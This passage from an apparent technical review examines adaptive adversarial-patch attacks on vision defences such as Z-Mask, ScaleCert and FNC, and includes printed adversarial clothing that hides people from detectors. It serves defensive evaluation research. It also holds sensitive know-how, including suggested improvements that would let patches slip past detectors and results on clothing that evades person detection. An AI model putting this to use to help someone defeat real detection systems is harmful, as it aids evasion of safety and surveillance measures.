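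The patch is $\delta$, and the average runs over images $x$ and random changes $\gamma$ in the patch's position and appearance. $\mathcal{L}_{OZ}$ measures over-activation in the network's internal layers, and $\mathcal{L}_{Adv}$ falls as the network makes larger errors. With $\beta=1$, the attack is an ordinary one. Lower values of $\beta$ favour weaker activations at the expense of some damage.

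Rossolini and colleagues made one large patch for each of ten values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 1.0, and tested them on the segmentation network DDRNet. The ordinary patch reduced the undefended network's mIoU to 53.2, compared with 76.1 for a random patch of the same size. As $\beta$ fell, both over-activation and damage declined. Before this test, they had fitted Z-Mask's thresholds using only patches with $\beta$ of at least 0.5, to exclude those that did little harm.

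Z-Mask detected the weaker patches better than HyperNeuron and FPDA, including some that had lost most of their effect. It also gave a higher mIoU than MaskNet, Local Gradient Smoothing or no defence at almost every $\beta$. The comparison favours Z-Mask somewhat, because its thresholds were fitted to patches made with the same objective.

The curve is good evidence that large activations help a patch attack DDRNet, where the patch has to affect pixels some distance away.

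The curve is less informative about how little activation an effective patch needs, because minimising a weighted sum can miss the patches an attacker would most want. Suppose one patch does 20 units of damage with an over-activation of 10, and another does 8 units with an over-activation of 5. If the detector's threshold is 6, the attacker should choose the weaker patch, but no value of $\beta$ selects it. Above 0.33 the stronger patch minimises the sum, and below 0.33 a harmless patch with no over-activation does. To find the weaker patch, the attacker would have to maximise damage while keeping over-activation below 6.

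### Attacks on Z-Mask's mask and alarm

Rossolini and colleagues also attacked Z-Mask directly. Their Mask-Attack tries to make the soft mask $\tilde{M}$ differ from the true outline of the patch, $\bar{M}$:

$$\hat{\delta}_\alpha=\arg\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\gamma}\big[-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{BCE}(\tilde{M},\bar{M})+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{Adv}\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{BCE}$ is the binary cross-entropy, which increases as the two masks differ more. A successful attack could leave the patch uncovered or make Z-Mask cover other parts of the image. The Flag-Attack replaces this term with one that pushes the detection score $d$ below the alarm threshold $\lambda_0$, so that Z-Mask applies no mask.

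On DDRNet, neither attack reduced the defended network's performance below its level with ordinary patches at any of the eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. When Z-Mask missed every patch, the patches no longer did any noticeable harm. A similar attack on MaskNet did more damage at some values of $\alpha$. Rossolini and colleagues conclude that an attacker must reduce the over-activation to get past Z-Mask, and that doing so inevitably makes the patch less effective.

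Both attacks could be improved, so "inevitably" is too strong for these results. The adversarial loss in the formula uses the network's output for the unmasked image, but the defended system may run the network on a masked one. An attacker could use the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the final hard threshold and optimise the output the system returns.

The Flag-Attack also keeps lowering the score after it has escaped detection. The gradient of its detection term has magnitude 0.5 when $d$ equals the threshold and 0.88 when $d$ is two units below it. The pressure to weaken the activations therefore increases just when the attacker could strengthen them and still escape detection. A penalty that applies only above the threshold would avoid this. Either change could produce a patch that does moderate damage without being detected.

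### ScaleCert's penalty on the first layer

Han and colleagues ran a similar test on ResNet-50 before developing ScaleCert's proof. They optimised a universal "toaster" patch with the loss

$$-\log\Pr(\text{toaster}\mid x_p)+\alpha\sum(w_0*x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is the patched image, $w_0$ the weights of the first layer and $*$ a convolution. The second term penalises activation in that layer. The detector they were trying to evade slid a window over the first feature map and looked for a region where more than 90% of the positions were among the most active.

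When Han and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.01, the detection rate fell to 82.1% and the attack's success rate fell much more steeply, to 7.9%. They conclude that an attacker cannot have both a high success rate and a patch that is inconspicuous in the first layer.

The detection rate also counts clean images that were correctly passed, so it may understate how many patches the detector missed. If half of the images were clean and the detector passed all of them, a rate of 82.1% would mean it found only 64.2% of the patches.

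The penalty is a bigger problem. A convolution is linear, so if the formula is complete, the sum of its outputs is a weighted sum of pixel values. Its gradient pushes each pixel in a fixed direction, whatever the patch looks like, which can drive the patch towards flat areas of extreme colour and erase its adversarial pattern. Positive and negative outputs can also cancel, so a low total doesn't guarantee weak activations. The attack may have failed because of this crude penalty rather than because a patch needs strong first-layer activations. Yu and colleagues also measured a ratio of only 1.05 after ResNet-50's first stage for patches that nearly always succeeded, which gives little reason to expect such a need.

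Byrd Victorica and colleagues avoided this problem by penalising the detector's own output. Their attack on the object detector YOLOv2 minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}(p)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{SpaNN}(x,p)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary attack loss for a patch $p$, and the second term is the average score SpaNN gives to patched images. They trained five patches for each of seven values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.95. Once the patches began to evade SpaNN, their effect on YOLOv2 declined faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The strength of this test depends on how well the attack approximates gradients, because SpaNN uses hard thresholds and a clustering algorithm, neither of which has a useful derivative.

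These patches also evaded Themis and Jedi more often than the attacks in those defences' own papers had, although Byrd Victorica and colleagues had not optimised them for either. This suggests the original tests were too weak, but detection also fell because both defences raise an alarm only if covering a suspicious area changes the prediction, so they tend to miss patches that fail to fool the model.

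### FNC in other researchers' tests

Researchers who did not invent FNC have tested it against adaptive attacks. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own defence, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to find and repaint the patch. They used 512 ImageNet images that the undefended network had classified correctly and ran each attack for 100 steps. The table shows their results, in per cent, next to the original results for FNC with $\alpha=1.1$.

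| Test | Network | Patch | Clean, with FNC | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with FNC |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | Inception-V3 | LaVAN | 74.3 | 0.3 | 59.0 |
| Kang and colleagues | Inception-V3 | LaVAN | 91.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 |
| Kang and colleagues | Inception-V3 | Brown-style | 91.0 | 0.0 | 61.3 |
| Kang and colleagues | Swin-S | LaVAN | 91.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kang and colleagues | Swin-S | Brown-style | 91.8 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

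The retest figures for Inception-V3 are worse than the original ones, although they look slightly better because the original test included images that the model misclassified even without a patch. Its undefended clean accuracy was 77.9%, so the original 59.0% corresponds to at most 76% of the images it could classify, compared with 65% in the retest. FNC still prevented most of the errors.

A larger patch or a different attack objective could explain the gap, but this is hard to check because the main text of *DIFFender* gives no patch size. The attack was not stronger against every defence. Kang and colleagues report that Local Gradient Smoothing kept 50.4% accuracy against LaVAN patches on Inception-V3, whereas Yu and colleagues had reduced it to 1.7%. An attack that left this broken defence with so much accuracy may also have been too weak to find FNC's limits. It used a hundred steps,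 which is few for an attack of this kind. Gu and colleagues used up to 10,000 when they compared transformers and convolutional networks.

FNC hardly helped Swin-S, a transformer. Kang and colleagues attribute this to FNC being designed for convolutional feature maps, and *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) gives the same explanation. Layer normalisation probably contributes too, because it undoes much of the effect of reducing a token's norm.

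FNC made GDPA's generated patches more effective against the face-recognition network FaceNet, lowering accuracy from 56.3% without a defence to 39.8%. Kang and colleagues suggest that altering the whole image's features disrupts the local details that identify a face. But accuracy on clean images stayed at 100% with FNC, so this disruption would have to matter only when a patch is present. Clipping may preserve the direction of the patch's vectors while weakening the strong facial features that would otherwise outweigh them.

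### Larger patches and adversarial clothing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested how well FNC works as the patch grows. They attacked the object detector Faster R-CNN with patches meant to hide people and measured average precision (AP), which is mAP for a single category. With patches of the usual size, whose sides were 20% of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, the undefended detector had an AP of 37.3. With FNC, AP was at least 53.0, even against patches optimised through the clipping layers.

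They then lengthened the patch's sides in steps but kept it at 300 by 300 adjustable pixels, so the attacker had the same number of values to choose at every size. FNC's AP stayed above 60 against patches made for the undefended detector but fell quickly against adaptive patches. Once the adaptive patches reached 1.5 times the original side length, FNC no longer offered a significant advantage.

For a person whose box is 2.5 times as high as it is wide, this enlargement raises the patch's share of the box from 12% to 26%. FNC's formula helps explain why patch size matters. Suppose vectors of length 20 occupy 4% of a feature map and all others have length 1. With a limit of 1.1 times the mean length, FNC shortens the long vectors to 1.9. If they occupy 9% of the map, 2.25 times the area, FNC shortens them only to 3.0, and their share of the total length after clipping rises from 7% to 23%.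 The adaptive patches may have exploited this weaker clipping or relied more on the direction of their vectors. The experiment did not record feature norms, so its results can't be used to tell which.

Clothing can cover much more of a person than a patch can. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with FNC against two printed-clothing attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested it against a third, Texture3D, which optimises the colours of a shirt and trousers on a 3D model. The next table gives the AP for detecting people. The last column is for a detector trained on images with faint noise but no patches, and with no limits on its features. The attacks on both defences were adaptive.

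| Attack | Area altered | No defence | FNC | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvPatch | One square per person | 37.3 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| AdvTexture | Clothes, repeating pattern | 0.2 | 6.0 | 30.5 |
| AdvCaT | Clothes, camouflage pattern | 0.3 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
| Texture3D | Clothes, any pattern | 0.03 | 0.91 | 5.97 |

The two papers share authors and their patch results match, so the results probably come from one measurement, not two independent ones. Both papers tested the original FNC. Its successor, feature norm suppressing, uses a channel-aware norm for detectors and might perform differently.

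FNC gave little protection against any of the clothing. Covering the person did not cause the failure by itself, since the AP was 89.05 when the clothes had a random texture. Adversarial training, which does not limit feature norms, helped much more against the two restricted patterns. Li and colleagues trained a detector on patches and faint noise together and raised the AP to 60.2 against AdvTexture and 56.4 against AdvCaT. For attacks that cover a whole object, changing what the features respond to evidently works better than limiting their norms.

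Zhang and colleagues also printed four of their textures on clothes and filmed two people wearing them. An outfit made to fool the undefended detector hid the wearer from it in 96.1% of frames and from the FNC version in 95.3%, so the attacker did not need to know about FNC. An outfit made to fool the undefended, adversarially trained and FNC detectors together succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against each of nine defences.

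Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because the camera then saw less of the pattern. This fits the results for larger patches. When an attacker controls enough of the object, the altered features have little other evidence to outweigh, so they don't need to be exceptionally strong.

### Natural-looking and scattered patches

A patch can also avoid the usual signs of an attack by resembling an ordinary picture. RHDE, one of the attacks in *DIFFender*, uses realistic stickers and searches for the best place to put them. It reduced the undefended Inception-V3's accuracy only to 39.8%, so it was much weaker than the optimised patterns. But FNC raised accuracy by only 6.7 points against RHDE, to 46.5%, compared with 61.3 points against Brown-style patches. Long feature vectors therefore seem to matter less for these stickers. Some of the stickers may work by hiding an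 important part of the object, which clipping cannot restore.

Wu, Wang and colleagues published NAPGuard in 2024 to detect natural-looking patches. It suppresses coarser image content, then searches the image itself with an object detector trained to recognise patches by their fine, high-frequency detail. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested it against a patch made by a diffusion model, using the images in which the attack succeeded and their clean versions. NAPGuard was right for 65.9% of these images, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues' printed clothes hid people equally often with and without NAPGuard. Detecting patches by learned visual signs instead of activations therefore does not remove the problem, because an attack can lack those signs too.

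Other attacks do not confine the perturbation to a single compact patch. DorPatch (2024) spreads its perturbation over the image and makes it robust to occlusion, so covering one part does not stop the attack. This mainly challenges certified defences that assume one patch of known size, but spreading the perturbation should also reduce the activation needed at any one position.

In the derivation for ResNet-50, the minimum ratio was 1.4 for a small patch on the central cell of the final feature map. If sixteen small squares are instead spaced evenly over the image, and each has a Gaussian influence with a standard deviation of 71 pixels, the total change is equivalent to about 35 equally affected cells and the minimum ratio falls to about 1.0. Under the derivation's most favourable assumptions for the attacker, the altered vectors could then be shorter than the clean ones. Real squares may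 be too small to steer the features that precisely, so the calculation shows only that the need for large norms weakens as the perturbation spreads.

### Where the attacker faces a real trade-off

A trade-off is real if avoiding large activations weakens every effective patch, not just the patches that one optimiser found. Only PatchGuard's dilemma has been proved to meet this standard, and only for networks with small receptive fields. In an ordinary pooled classifier, a small, compact patch must still cause a large change somewhere in the final feature map. FNC's partial success in Kang and colleagues' tests supports the view that long feature vectors are the easiest way to cause that change. An attacker can rely less on long vectors by covering more area, and the results for enlarged patches and clothing suggest that this is often enough.

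Z-Mask's $\beta$ experiment shows a trade-off, but only for the patches its objective could produce and in a network where the damage had to spread beyond the patch. The Mask-Attack and Flag-Attack results show only that two attacks failed, and both could be improved. ScaleCert's experiment is even weaker evidence, because its penalty may have destroyed the patch's pattern directly. The adaptive attack on STRAP-ViT also failed, but the paper gives too little detail to judge how hard the attacker tried.
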